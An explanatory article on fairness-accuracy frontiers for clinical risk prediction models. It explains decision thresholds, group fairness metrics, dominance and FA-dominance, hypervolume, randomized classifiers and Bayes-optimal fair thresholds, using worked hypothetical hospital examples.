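# Fairness-accuracy frontiers in clinical risk prediction: how to judge whether one fair classifier dominates another

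## Risk scores, decision thresholds and the measures on the two axes

A clinical risk prediction model estimates the probability that a patient has a disease, or will develop one within a stated period, from data such as age, symptoms and laboratory results. Hospitals use the estimate to decide who gets a further test, an operation or a place in a care programme. Such a model can work better for one group of patients than for another, for instance by catching most cases of a disease in men but a much smaller share in women. Computer scientists have proposed many methods for reducing these differences, usually with some loss of accuracy. They compare the methods on a plot with accuracy on one axis and inequality between groups on the other. The best points a method can reach on that plot form its fairness-accuracy frontier, and developers claim that a new method is better when its frontier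 lies beyond those of other methods. The significance of that claim depends first on what the two axes measure.

### From a probability to an action

Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah (2020), in *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction*, represent a patient's data as a list of numbers X and the outcome as Y, which is 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not. The model is a function f that estimates P(Y = 1 | X) from X, and this estimate, a number between 0 and 1, is the patient's risk score. A decision threshold T turns the score into a prediction Ŷ, which is 1 when f(X) ≥ T and 0 otherwise. The score and the threshold together form the classifier, which flags the patient when Ŷ = 1.

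In *What makes clinical machine learning fair?*, Hoche, Mineeva and colleagues (2025) describe their intensive care model, trained on records from a hospital in Bern. Every five minutes, it estimates whether a patient's circulation will fail within the next 12 hours. It warns staff only when the estimate is above a threshold.

Choosing a decision threshold is more a medical question than a statistical one. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, discuss this choice for ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Experts often recommend a threshold of 10% for choosing advanced over conservative surgery. A surgeon who follows it accepts up to nine advanced operations on benign tumours for every one on a malignant tumour, and so treats the benefit of the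 right operation as nine times the harm of a needless one. Every threshold T implies a ratio of harm to benefit, T/(1 − T), which decision analysts use to calculate their main measure, net benefit. Clinicians from different countries considered thresholds from 5% to 40% reasonable for ADNEX. Matos, Van Calster and colleagues (2026) note in *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models* that guidelines for heart disease use 7.5% and 20%. All of these thresholds are below 50%, which matters for the accuracy axis.

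### Measures of accuracy

Once there is a threshold, every patient falls into one of four cells. When Van Calster and colleagues applied ADNEX at 10% to 894 women, the counts were these:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Malignant tumour (434 women) | 414 true positives | 20 false negatives |
| Benign tumour (460 women) | 164 false positives | 296 true negatives |

Four rates follow by division.

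- True positive rate (TPR, also sensitivity or recall): the share of real cases that the classifier flags, 414/434 = 95%.
- False positive rate (FPR): the share of people without the disease whom it flags anyway, 164/460 = 36%.
- Positive predictive value (PPV, also precision): the share of flagged patients who have the disease, 414/578 = 72%.
- Accuracy: the share of all patients whom it classifies correctly, 710/894 = 79%.

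The TPR and FPR are conditioned on the true outcome, which is unknown when the prediction is made. A woman who has been told she is high-risk would rather know the PPV, the proportion of patients classified as high-risk who have or develop the condition.

Accuracy is the usual choice for the plot, but it is awkward in medicine because it counts a missed cancer and a needless operation as the same mistake. If the probabilities are correct, a 50% threshold always maximises accuracy, because a flag is more likely to be right than wrong only above that point. A surgeon who uses a 10% threshold therefore gives up accuracy on purpose. Accuracy can also fall when a model's probabilities improve. ADNEX had underestimated risk in these women, and when Van Calster and colleagues corrected its probabilities, its accuracy at the 10% threshold got worse. Accuracy is even more misleading for rare diseases,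 since a classifier that flags nobody is 98% accurate if 2% of patients have the disease.

Three other measures apply to the risk score itself, before any threshold. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the disease gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it; 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the risk score and the outcome, so lower is better. Calibration measures whether, among patients given a risk of p, a share p has the disease. A model can do well on one measure and badly on another. ADNEX had an AUROC of 0.91, but the women had 23% more malignant tumours than the sum of its predicted probabilities. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged, but no woman would reach the threshold.

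### Measures of fairness

The other axis shows a fairness gap, the difference between two groups on some chosen rate, with zero as perfect parity. Write A for the group a patient belongs to, with values a and b. Three gaps account for most of the literature on frontiers:

Demographic parity gap = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) − P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b)

Equal opportunity gap = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = a) − P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = b) = TPR(a) − TPR(b)

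Equalized odds gap = the larger of |TPR(a) − TPR(b)| and |FPR(a) − FPR(b)|

Demographic parity requires the model to flag the same proportion of patients in each group, without taking into account who has the disease. Equal opportunity requires only that patients with the disease be equally likely to be flagged in both groups. Equalized odds also requires that patients without the disease have the same chance of a false alarm in both groups.

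Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, introduced the second and third criteria because they thought the first was seriously flawed. A hospital could meet demographic parity by flagging the right patients in one group and the wrong patients in the other, as long as it flagged the same proportion of each group. Demographic parity also rules out a perfect classifier, one that flags every sick patient and no one else, when the disease is more common in one group. Their examples were loans and college places, where Y = 1 is the good outcome. In a clinic, Y = 1 is usually the illness, so equal opportunity fits best when a flag brings help. When a flag brings major surgery, the false positive rate deserves as much attention as the true positive rate.

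A gap in rates is easier to judge as a number of patients. In the intensive-care model, Hoche and colleagues found a lower true positive rate for men than for women. For 1,000 men and 1,000 women with the same number of circulatory failures, the model would miss 23 more of them among the men. They called the difference statistically significant but small, and possibly acceptable. (Their table of definitions gives equalized odds as "same AUROC", which is too loose. Two groups can have equal areas under differently shaped curves, and then their error rates differ at the threshold in use.)

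Cruz and Hardt (2023) use the above formula for the equalized odds gap in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, and with more than two groups they take the largest difference between any pair. Other researchers add or average the differences in true and false positive rates, so figures reported as "equalized odds" in different papers may not be comparable. Matos and colleagues, who reviewed 63 fairness metrics for clinical models, rate the equalized odds gap "inadvisable" because a single number hides which of the two rates is unequal. They would use the equal opportunity gap with caution, and alongside the gap in false positive rates. A two-axis plot has room for only one fairness measure, so whoever draws it has to choose one and cannot follow this advice in full.

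Clinical researchers who study fairness mostly use measures of this family. Liu, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *A scoping review and evidence gap analysis of clinical AI fairness*, found that 93% of 467 papers compared groups, most of them on some measure of performance. People who build prominent risk models rarely use such measures. Rountree, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reporting of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, reviewed 45 highly cited papers on models for cardiovascular disease and COVID-19 and found that none evaluated a fairness metric.

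### Why the criteria conflict

Suppose a model assigns every patient a risk of either 5% or 30%, and is perfectly calibrated in two groups of 1,000 patients each. In group A, 500 patients have a risk of 30% and 500 have a risk of 5%, which makes 175 cases of the disease. In group B, only 100 patients have a risk of 30% and 900 have a risk of 5%, which makes 75 cases. The hospital flags every patient with a risk above 10%.

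Flagged patients in both groups now have a 30% chance of disease. The classifier catches 150 of the 175 cases in group A (86%) but only 30 of the 75 in group B (40%). It flags 42% of the healthy people in group A and 8% of those in group B. Overall, it flags half of group A and a tenth of group B. All three criteria therefore fail by wide margins, even though no patient's risk estimate is wrong. They fail because group B has less disease, and a larger share of its cases occur in people whose data give little sign of it.

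Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, put the conflict in one line. If p is the share of a group that has the disease, then

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

In a group of N patients with disease prevalence p, the classifier catches TPR × p × N cases. For each case it catches, it raises an average of (1 − PPV)/PPV false alarms. The false positive rate is the total number of false alarms divided by the number of healthy patients, (1 − p) × N. So if two groups have the same PPV and TPR but different prevalence, their false positive rates must differ, unless the classifier raises no false alarms or catches no cases.

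Her paper examined a dispute over COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates the risk that a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica had criticised the tool for unequal error rates between Black and white defendants, and its maker replied that its PPV was equal for the two groups. Both sides were right about the numbers, which was possible because 51% of the Black defendants in the data had reoffended, compared with 39% of the white defendants.

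Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a companion result for risk scores without a threshold. They considered three conditions: calibration within each group, the same average score for the sick in both groups, and the same average score for the healthy in both. A score can meet all three only if the groups have equal rates of disease or the model predicts perfectly. Even meeting all three approximately requires nearly equal rates of disease or nearly perfect prediction.

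Better data would not solve the problem either. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, worked out how an ideal model, one that returns the true probability of disease given the data, would behave under six patterns of difference between groups. When the data include group membership, the ideal model is equally well calibrated for every group under all six patterns, but equal error rates are not guaranteed under any of them. When the data omit group membership, equal error rates are guaranteed under one pattern, in which the disease is more common in one group but sick patients look alike in both groups, and so do healthy patients. The most accurate model on a frontier will therefore usually have a gap in error rates between groups, and that gap alone is not evidence that anyone built the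 model badly.

### Where a fairness method can act

A fairness method can intervene on the data, during training, or on the thresholds afterwards.

Preprocessing changes the data before training, for example by resampling them so that a small group counts for more, or by correcting the outcome labels. Hoche and colleagues corrected the labels. Their data did not record circulatory failure, so they inferred it from low blood pressure and high lactate. This definition fitted neurological patients poorly because doctors use drugs to keep their blood pressure high, and the true positive rate for these patients was 0.48. Raising the blood pressure cut-off for them increased the rate to 0.63, whereas adjusting the finished score or training separate models had brought no improvement. Part of the gain may have occurred because the new definition changed which episodes count as failures.

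Inprocessing changes how the model is trained. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, which measures how far predictions are from outcomes. The usual fair version minimises loss + λR, where R is a penalty that grows with the fairness gap and λ is the penalty's weight. Setting λ = 0 gives the base model, which is trained without a fairness constraint.

Post-processing keeps the risk score unchanged and picks a separate threshold for each group. Hardt and colleagues showed how to find the thresholds that maximize accuracy, or minimize another measure of loss, while satisfying equal opportunity or equalized odds. At the time of use, the method needs only the score and the patient's group, though it sometimes has to flag a fraction of patients at random to make the groups' rates match exactly. A relaxed version allows a gap between those rates up to a chosen size, called the slack.

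### The plot

Each classifier gives one point. *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2026) pairs each classifier's accuracy with the absolute size of its gap, and defines the frontier as the pairs that no other classifier dominates. One classifier dominates another if it is at least as good on both measures and better on at least one. A method gives a curve as its setting varies. Raising λ or tightening the slack moves the point towards a smaller gap and usually lower accuracy. Cruz and Hardt drew such a plot for predicting income from US census data, with a point for each of 1,000 trained models and a line for post-processing a single model as the slack increased from zero in steps of 0.01.

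The plot should show the fairness and accuracy that each setting achieves rather than the setting itself, because a λ of 10 in one method has no counterpart in another. *Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency* (2026) compares settings this way. It measures unfairness between similar individuals instead of groups, but its finding that the choice of accuracy measure can change which settings lie on the frontier applies to group fairness too. On FLCHAIN, a dataset for predicting survival, three settings of a model lay on the frontier when the accuracy axis showed how well the model ranked patients, but only one did when the axis showed a measure related to the Brier score.

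The choice of axis can matter far more than that. Here are four classifiers for the two groups of 1,000 patients above, all built on the same risk score:

| Rule | Accuracy | Equal opportunity gap | Cases missed (of 250) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag everyone above 10% | 75.5% | 46 points | 70 |
| Also flag 76% of group B's low-risk patients, at random | 44.6% | 0 | 36 |
| Flag only 47% of group A's high-risk patients, at random | 80.8% | 0 | 150 |
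| Flag nobody | 87.5% | 0 | 250 |

The second rule closes the gap by finding more of the disease in group B, but it adds about 650 false alarms. The third closes it by finding less of the disease in group A, which critics call levelling down. The third rule has higher accuracy because no patient in the example has a risk above 50%, so withdrawing a flag is more likely to remove an error than to create one. For the same reason, the classifier that never flags anyone has the best-placed point of the four.

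## What it means for one classifier to dominate another

The rule that flags nobody came out ahead because of what the two axes measure. Every claim that one fairness method beats another depends on the same kind of comparison. In a hypothetical hospital, group A has 500 patients, 100 of whom have a disease, and group B has 500 patients, 50 of whom have it. We compare four classifiers, and the fairness gap is the difference in true positive rates between the two groups.

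| Classifier | Group A: cases found, false alarms | Group B: cases found, false alarms | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 80, 60 | 30, 45 | 85.5% | 0.20 |
| Q | 80, 60 | 37, 90 | 81.7% | 0.06 |
| R | 80, 64 | 38, 64 | 84.0% | 0.04 |
| S | 80, 60 | 33, 73 | 83.0% | 0.14 |

Classifier P finds 80% of the cases in group A and 60% of those in group B, so the gap between the groups is 0.20. Among 1,000 patients, it misses 40 cases and raises 105 false alarms, for a total of 145 errors.

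### Comparing two classifiers

R is more accurate than Q and has a smaller gap, so R dominates Q. The dominance is strict because R is better on both measures. Ordinary dominance, which some researchers call weak dominance, also allows a tie on one measure.

Suppose we alter P so that it raises ten more false alarms in group A. Its accuracy falls to 84.5%, but its gap stays at 0.20 because false alarms don't affect the true positive rate. P dominates the altered version, though not strictly. *The Fairness-Accuracy Pareto Front* (Wei and Niethammer, 2021) calls a classifier Pareto optimal if no other dominates it, and weakly Pareto optimal if no other is better on every measure. The altered P is only weakly Pareto optimal, and nobody would have a reason to choose it over P.

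Neither P nor Q dominates the other, because P is 3.8 points more accurate and Q has the smaller fairness gap. A hospital that switches from P to Q finds seven more cases in group B and raises 45 more false alarms there, or about six for each extra case found. A surgeon who accepts nine false alarms per case, as a 10% threshold implies, would make the switch, but someone who counts all errors equally would keep P. Dominance can rank two classifiers only when these two people would agree on the ranking.

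### From classifiers to frontiers

The frontier of the four classifiers consists of P and R. R dominates both Q and S, and nothing dominates P. Without R, the other three would all be on the frontier, so whether a classifier is on it depends on the other classifiers compared as well as on its own performance. Adding the rule that flags nobody would also change the frontier, because that rule dominates Q, R and S. It makes 150 errors, one for each missed case, so its accuracy is 85.0%, and its gap is zero. Researchers have good reason to leave this rule off their plots, but a frontier made from the remaining classifiers shows only the best trade-offs among those they tried, which can be well short of the best that any classifier could reach.

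A fairness method gives a different classifier at each setting, so comparing two methods means comparing two sets of classifiers. *Analyzing Dominance Move (MIP-DoM) Indicator for Multi- and Many-objective Optimization* (2020) gives the standard definition, under which one set dominates another if, for every member of the second, some member of the first dominates it. Saying that one method lies beyond another's frontier should mean that its set of classifiers dominates the other's in this sense.

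Suppose P and Q are two settings of an old method and R is the only result of a new one. R dominates Q but not P, so the new method does not lie beyond the old method's frontier. It would if a second setting of the new method had an accuracy of 86% and a gap of 0.18, because that classifier would dominate P.

The literal definition is hard to meet when both methods build on the same base model. Each method returns that model when the fairness constraint is switched off, so both sets of classifiers contain it. If the base model is the most accurate classifier in the comparison, nothing dominates it, so neither method dominates the other. A more reasonable requirement is that the new method be at least as good everywhere and better over some range of fairness gaps that a hospital might accept.

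### Choosing between two classifiers by chance

With R set aside, neither P nor Q dominates S, because P has a larger gap than S and Q is less accurate. But the hospital could toss a coin for each patient and follow P on heads and Q on tails. Its expected accuracy would be halfway between the two, at 83.6%. The true positive rate would stay at 80% in group A and average 67% in group B, for a gap of 0.13. The coin toss therefore dominates S. A weighted coin would also dominate S if it chose P for between 35% and 57% of patients.

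Grgić-Hlača, Zafar and colleagues (2017), in *On Fairness, Diversity and Randomness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, worked out which measures average in this way. Accuracy and the true positive rate do, because each is a share of a fixed set of people. Positive predictive value does not, because its denominator is the number of people flagged, which differs between classifiers. In group B, the predictive value is 40% for P and 29% for Q. Their average is 34.6%, but the coin toss gives 33.2% because Q flags more people and so has more weight.

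A mixture's fairness gap is the average of its two classifiers' gaps only if both favour the same group. If they favour opposite groups, the gaps partly or wholly cancel, so a mixture of two unfair classifiers can be fair. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues give an extreme example where high values of a feature indicate a positive outcome for men and a negative one for women. Any single linear classifier that accepts men and women at equal rates is right only half the time. Tossing a coin to choose between a classifier that accepts only women and one that accepts only men also accepts men and women at equal rates, but is right 75% of the time. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (2018) builds such mixtures into training, on the grounds that they allow better trade-offs than single classifiers.

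On the plot, mixtures of P and Q form the straight line between them, and S lies on the worse side of that line. Wei and Niethammer point out that minimizing the usual training objective, error plus λ times unfairness, cannot produce such points. S has a lower sum than P only if λ is above 0.42, and a lower sum than Q only if λ is below 0.16, so no value of λ selects S.

Their alternative, the Chebyshev method, measures how far a classifier falls short of the best achievable value on each axis, weights the two shortfalls, and minimises the larger. With error weighted three times as heavily as the gap, it would select S from among P, Q and S. But choosing at random between two other classifiers beats any classifier in a dent in the frontier, so finding S helps only a hospital that cannot randomise.

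### Is a coin toss acceptable in medicine?

Suppose classifiers P and Q apply thresholds to the same risk score and treat group A identically. In group B, Q flags everyone P flags plus 52 more people, seven of whom have the disease. If a coin flip is used to choose between P and Q, the result affects only those 52 people.

*Active Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2018) collects the main objections to randomizing. The hospital would be ignoring information it already has about these patients. Chance would decide which patients lose out, and they need not be those whose diagnosis was most uncertain. *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization* (2022) adds that the same person may get different answers on different occasions. That would be a problem for a model like the one in Bern, which makes a new prediction every five minutes. If a fair coin decided each time whether to raise an alarm,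 a borderline patient would have a 1 in 4,096 chance of getting through an hour without one. To avoid this, the hospital would have to toss once per patient and keep the result.

Some scholars defend lotteries, mostly for allocating scarce resources. *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (2024) notes that COVID-19 treatments have been allocated by lottery. In *Fairness and randomness in decision-making*, Vredenburgh (2025) argues that using a threshold to turn predictions into decisions is sometimes unfair and that a lottery would be fairer. She draws on the philosopher John Broome's view that fairness means satisfying people's claims in proportion to their strength. Two patients just above and just below a threshold have almost equal claims, but only the first receives the resource. A weighted lottery would give them similar chances.

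*We Should Not Use Randomization Procedures to Allocate Scarce Life-Saving Resources* takes the opposing view. It also observes that defenders of the fairness argument accept a drawback of lotteries, which are less likely to help the person with the strongest claim. The public seems reluctant to leave such decisions to chance, but not wholly opposed. In *Fair allocation of resources in the moral dilemma of triage*, participants could choose which of two patients should get a ventilator or leave the decision to chance. They left it to chance in 20.3% of the pairs, although 61.6% of participants did so at least once.

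Clinical trials routinely randomise patients, but under conditions that the coin toss does not meet. *The ethics of clinical trials* explains that participants consent to being randomised. The prevailing view in research ethics also requires equipoise, meaning genuine uncertainty about which treatment is better. The 52 patients have not consented, and the hospital has some information about which of them are ill from their risk scores.

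The argument for lotteries is also weak here because it works best for people with equal claims, and these patients have different scores. The hospital could instead flag the 26 with the highest scores. If the score ranks them any better than chance, this should find more of the seven cases than the 3.5 expected from a coin toss, with the same number of flags. An intermediate threshold would then dominate the coin toss, which dominates S, so the hospital can reject S without randomizing. Randomizing is hard to avoid only when many patients have the same score, as in the earlier example with two levels of risk.

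### Requiring an improvement for each group

R dominates Q even though it performs worse in group A. There, R raises four more false alarms than Q and finds no more cases, so the error rate rises from 16.0% to 16.8%. In group B, the error rate falls from 20.6% to 15.2%. Overall accuracy combines the two groups, so it shows the net improvement but not the higher error rate in group A.

Liang, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithm Design*, proposed a comparison that keeps the groups separate, called FA-dominance (for fairness and accuracy). Write e(A) and e(B) for the two groups' error rates under the new classifier, and e′(A) and e′(B) for the rates under the old one. The new classifier FA-dominates the old one if

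e(A) ≤ e′(A), e(B) ≤ e′(B) and |e(A) − e(B)| ≤ |e′(A) − e′(B)|

with at least one of the three inequalities strict. R fails the first condition against Q, so it does not FA-dominate Q. (With only 500 patients in the group, four false alarms could easily be chance.)

The definition picks out changes that people with very different values would all support. Liang and colleagues call a preference consistent with it a fairness-accuracy preference, and give several examples. A utilitarian minimises the average error over all patients. A Rawlsian, named after the philosopher John Rawls, minimises the error of the worse-off group. An egalitarian minimises the difference between the groups and uses the average only to break ties. Here is how each would rank three of the classifiers:

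| Classifier | Error in A | Error in B | Average (utilitarian) | Worst group (Rawlsian) | Difference (egalitarian) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 16.0% | 13.0% | 14.5% | 16.0% | 3.0 points |
| Q | 16.0% | 20.6% | 18.3% | 20.6% | 4.6 points |
| R | 16.8% | 15.2% | 16.0% | 16.8% | 1.6 points |

All three prefer R to Q, but R does not FA-dominate Q because the class of permitted preferences is much wider than these three. It includes people who weight the groups unequally, and someone who counted an error in group A as more than 6.75 times as bad as one in group B could prefer Q. Few hospitals could defend such a weight, so R's failure to dominate is a weak argument for keeping Q, though the hospital can learn from it which patients would be worse off under R.

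The egalitarian's choice of R over P is more contentious, since both groups have a higher error rate under R. Liang and colleagues keep such preferences in the class without endorsing them, partly because some people hold them. They cite an experiment on dividing money in which 31% of subjects chose a more equal split that left nobody better off and someone worse off. Moving from P to R looks like levelling down when measured by errors, but R finds eight more cases in group B and loses none in group A.

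Liang and colleagues' main definition uses the same error rate for accuracy and for fairness. Neither group's error may rise and the difference between groups may not widen, so any improvement must lower the worse-off group's error. P and Q have equal error rates in group A, but P has a lower error rate in group B and a smaller difference between groups. P therefore FA-dominates Q when the gap is in error rates, but the two are incomparable when the gap is in true positive rates. A claim of FA-dominance is hard to interpret without knowing which gap it uses.

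*Testing the Fairness-Accuracy Improvability of Algorithms* (Auerbach, Liang and colleagues, 2025) allows separate measures for accuracy and fairness, as in the comparison of R with Q. It also makes all three inequalities strict, so each group's accuracy must rise and the gap must shrink. It requires improvement in both groups because a single average builds in weights that may be wrong for the application.

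A toy example in *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation* (Saini, Hernandez and colleagues, 2025) shows why strictness matters once the measures are separate. A model gives a favourable prediction to neither of the two people in group A and to three of the four in group B. After retraining, only one person in group B still gets a favourable prediction. Of the two who lost theirs, one deserved it and the other did not, so accuracy stays the same in each group and at 67% overall. The demographic parity gap falls from 75 points to 25. The new model therefore FA-dominates the old one under weak inequalities, even though nobody in group A has gained anything, but it does not under Auerbach and colleagues' version.

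Even the strict version cannot rule out every useless classifier. In the invented hospital, flagging nobody does not FA-dominate R, because it raises the error rate in group A to 20%. But it lowers the error rate in group B to 10%. If the disease were as rare in group A, flagging nobody could easily lower both error rates and close the gap between them.

### Hypervolume and crossing frontiers

Researchers who compare many methods on many datasets often want one number per frontier. The most popular is the hypervolume, which is an area when the plot has two axes. With error on one axis and the gap on the other, lower is better on both. Researchers fix a worst point, often (1, 1), and each classifier dominates the rectangle between itself and that point. The hypervolume is the total area of these rectangles, with overlaps counted once.

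R has an error of 0.160 and a gap of 0.04, so its rectangle has an area of 0.840 × 0.96 = 0.806. P's rectangle has an area of 0.855 × 0.80 = 0.684, and Q's has an area of 0.817 × 0.94 = 0.768. The rectangles for P and Q overlap by 0.817 × 0.80 = 0.654, so together they cover 0.798. The new method therefore has the larger hypervolume with R alone. But R does not dominate P, and a hospital that cares most about accuracy would still choose P.

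If one frontier dominates another, its hypervolume is larger, provided the worst point is bad enough. *Expected Hypervolume Maximization for Multiobjective Optimization under Uncertainties* (2026) requires every point on the true frontier to dominate the worst point. But a larger hypervolume does not imply dominance, and when neither frontier dominates the other, the choice of worst point can determine which has the larger hypervolume. In an example from *Dominance Move* (2017), the first of two solution sets has the larger hypervolume (44 to 40) when the worst point is (11, 9), but the smaller one (48 to 49) when the worst point is (10, 11).

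The same reversal occurs in the invented hospital. Suppose its managers consider any accuracy below 80% useless and move the worst point to an error of 0.20, leaving the worst gap at 1. R's hypervolume is now 0.04 × 0.96 = 0.038, while P and Q together have 0.046. The ranking reverses because moving the worst point changes the relative weight of accuracy and fairness. With the worst point at (1, 1), raising R's accuracy by one point adds about as much to its rectangle as reducing its gap by one point. With the new worst point, the accuracy gain adds 24 times as much as the gap reduction. Choosing a worst point therefore means judging how much accuracy fairness is worth, and (1, 1) is no more neutral than any other choice. Using (1, 1) also gives the rule that flags nobody a hypervolume of 0.85, higher than that of either method.

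The two methods' frontiers cross, so which method is better depends on the largest gap the hospital will accept. If the limit is 0.05, only R qualifies. If it is 0.10, Q also qualifies, but R is more accurate. Once the limit reaches 0.20, P is the most accurate choice. If the hospital allows mixtures of P and Q, the old method overtakes R at a gap of about 0.145 instead of 0.20. A reader can find the best choice for any limit from a plot of both frontiers, but not from the two hypervolumes alone, which don't show whether or where the frontiers cross.

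Saini and colleagues used hypervolume, with the worst point at (1, 1), to rank three ways of weighting the records in a model's training data across 11 datasets, two of them from screening for postpartum depression. When the axes were accuracy and demographic parity, weights found by a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and selects candidate solutions, had a significantly larger hypervolume than both alternatives on 10 of the 11 datasets. They chose hypervolume because it rewards frontiers that offer a wide range of trade-offs and lie close to the best possible one, and because it never ranks a frontier above one that dominates it. Hypervolume does have these properties, but a frontier can also gain area by reaching very small fairness gaps that the others do not reach, while being less accurate at the gaps a hospital would accept. To rule that out, a hospital would need the frontiers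 themselves, or at least each method's accuracy at a few gap limits chosen in advance.

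## Theory: the best trade-off any classifier could reach

The frontiers so far contained only classifiers that someone had tried. Theorists also study the frontier of the best trade-offs that any classifier could achieve with the same inputs. If a new method beats its rivals but lies far from this limit, someone may soon do much better. If it lies close to the limit, new fairness methods can add little, and a hospital that wants a better trade-off needs better data.

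The limit depends on the data the classifier has about each patient. Suppose 100 patients have identical records and 30 of them have the disease. No classifier can tell the 30 from the other 70, so the best risk estimate for each of the 100 is 30%. A patient's true risk here means the share of patients with the same data who have the disease. A new blood test that separated the sick from the healthy would change the true risks and move the limit.

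### The best classifier under a demographic parity penalty

Suppose a hospital knows every patient's group and true risk r, and wants to make as few errors as possible. Flagging a patient is wrong with probability 1 − r, and not flagging them is wrong with probability r. Flagging the patient therefore changes the expected number of errors by 1 − 2r, which is negative only when r is above 50%, so a 50% threshold maximises accuracy.

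Now suppose that threshold flags a larger share of group a than of group b, and the hospital decides to minimise the error rate plus λ times the demographic parity gap. Group a makes up a share p_a of the N patients, so one more flag there widens the gap by 1/(p_a N). One more error raises the error rate by 1/N. Measured in errors, then, the extra flag costs λ/p_a on top of the 1 − 2r, and it is worthwhile only if the total is negative:

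Flag a patient in group a if r > 1/2 + λ/(2p_a)

In group b an extra flag narrows the gap, so the sign reverses:

Flag a patient in group b if r > 1/2 − λ/(2p_b)

With two equal groups and λ = 0.1, the thresholds are 0.6 for group a and 0.4 for group b. If group b makes up 20% of patients, the thresholds become about 0.56 and 0.25. The smaller group's threshold moves further because each flag changes that group's rate more.

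Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban (2024), in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing*, derived this rule from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result about how to design the most powerful statistical test with a fixed rate of false positives. The two problems have the same structure, since in both the aim is to gain as much as possible within a fixed budget. (One of their corollaries prints the shift as λ/p_a, without the 2, but the theorem behind it gives the version above.)

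The same reasoning works for equal opportunity, except that only flags on sick patients change the gap, so the expected effect of a flag is proportional to the patient's risk r. The threshold becomes 1/(2 − λ/s_a) in the group with the higher true positive rate and 1/(2 + λ/s_b) in the other, where s_a and s_b are the shares of all patients who are sick members of each group. In the invented hospital with 1,000 patients, these shares are 10% for group A and 5% for group B, so λ = 0.05 gives thresholds of 67% for group A and 33% for group B. Equalized odds needs two penalties, one for the true positive rate and one for the false positive rate, but Zeng and colleagues proved that the best classifier still uses one threshold per group.

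Few clinicians would start from a 50% threshold, so the version with unequal costs is more useful in medicine. A hospital that prefers a 10% threshold gives a missed case a weight of 0.9 and a false alarm a weight of 0.1. Its demographic parity thresholds are then 10% plus or minus λ/p. For two groups of equal size (p = 0.5) and λ = 0.02, they are 14% and 6%.

### Why varying the penalty traces the whole frontier

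As λ rises from zero, the two thresholds move apart, the gap shrinks and errors increase. Zeng and colleagues proved that the gap never grows and the error never falls before the gap reaches zero. Every classifier along the way is on the frontier, and any other classifier on the frontier has the same error and gap as one of these. Varying λ until the gap reaches zero therefore traces the whole frontier.

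The penalty weight λ is the amount of accuracy lost per unit of the next small reduction in the gap. With groups of equal size and thresholds of 0.6 and 0.4, the next patient in group a to lose a flag has a risk of 60%. Removing the flag adds 0.2 expected errors and narrows the gap by 2/N. At this rate, narrowing the gap by one percentage point lowers accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, so λ is 0.1.

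The price rises as the gap shrinks. Take two groups of equal size, with true risks that range evenly from 0 to 100% in group a and from 0 to 80% in group b:

| λ | Thresholds (a, b) | Share flagged (a, b) | Gap | Extra errors per 10,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50%, 50% | 50%, 37.5% | 12.5 points | 0 |
| 0.028 | 52.8%, 47.2% | 47.2%, 41.0% | 6.25 points | 9 |
| 0.056 | 55.6%, 44.4% | 44.4%, 44.4% | 0 | 35 |

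Closing the first half of the gap adds 9 errors per 10,000 patients, and closing the second half adds another 26. The first predictions to change are for patients with risks close to 50%, for whom a flag is about as likely to be right as wrong. Later changes add more errors because they affect patients whose status is clearer. Zeng and colleagues proved that the limit is convex for every gap of this kind, so each further point of reduction adds at least as many errors as the last. If a method's curve is steep at the large-gap end, where the first reductions should add very few errors, the problem is probably the method rather than the data.

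The limit has no dents, because choosing at random between two classifiers would beat any classifier in a dent, and that random choice is itself a possible classifier. Wei and Niethammer's warning that a penalty cannot select a classifier in a dent in the frontier therefore does not apply here. Dents appear only when a researcher searches a narrower set, such as the networks that one training procedure produces.

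### What the theory implies for post-processing

The optimal rule uses a patient's data only to calculate the true risk, then applies two thresholds to achieve fairness. Post-processing can therefore reach the best possible trade-off if the risk score is accurate. Zeng and colleagues also developed methods for resampling the training data and for weighting errors during training, both designed to produce the same classifier as their post-processing method. In theory, the choice among the three types of method is a matter of convenience.

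Wilms and Heitz (2026), in *Fairness vs Performance*, extended the result to a much wider range of goals. The decision maker and the patients can have different gains and losses from each outcome, and the fairness score can be, for example, a difference between groups or the welfare of the worse-off group. They proved that every rule on the frontier applies a threshold to the true risk in each group. Their theorem covers only one fairness score at a time, so it does not apply to equalized odds.

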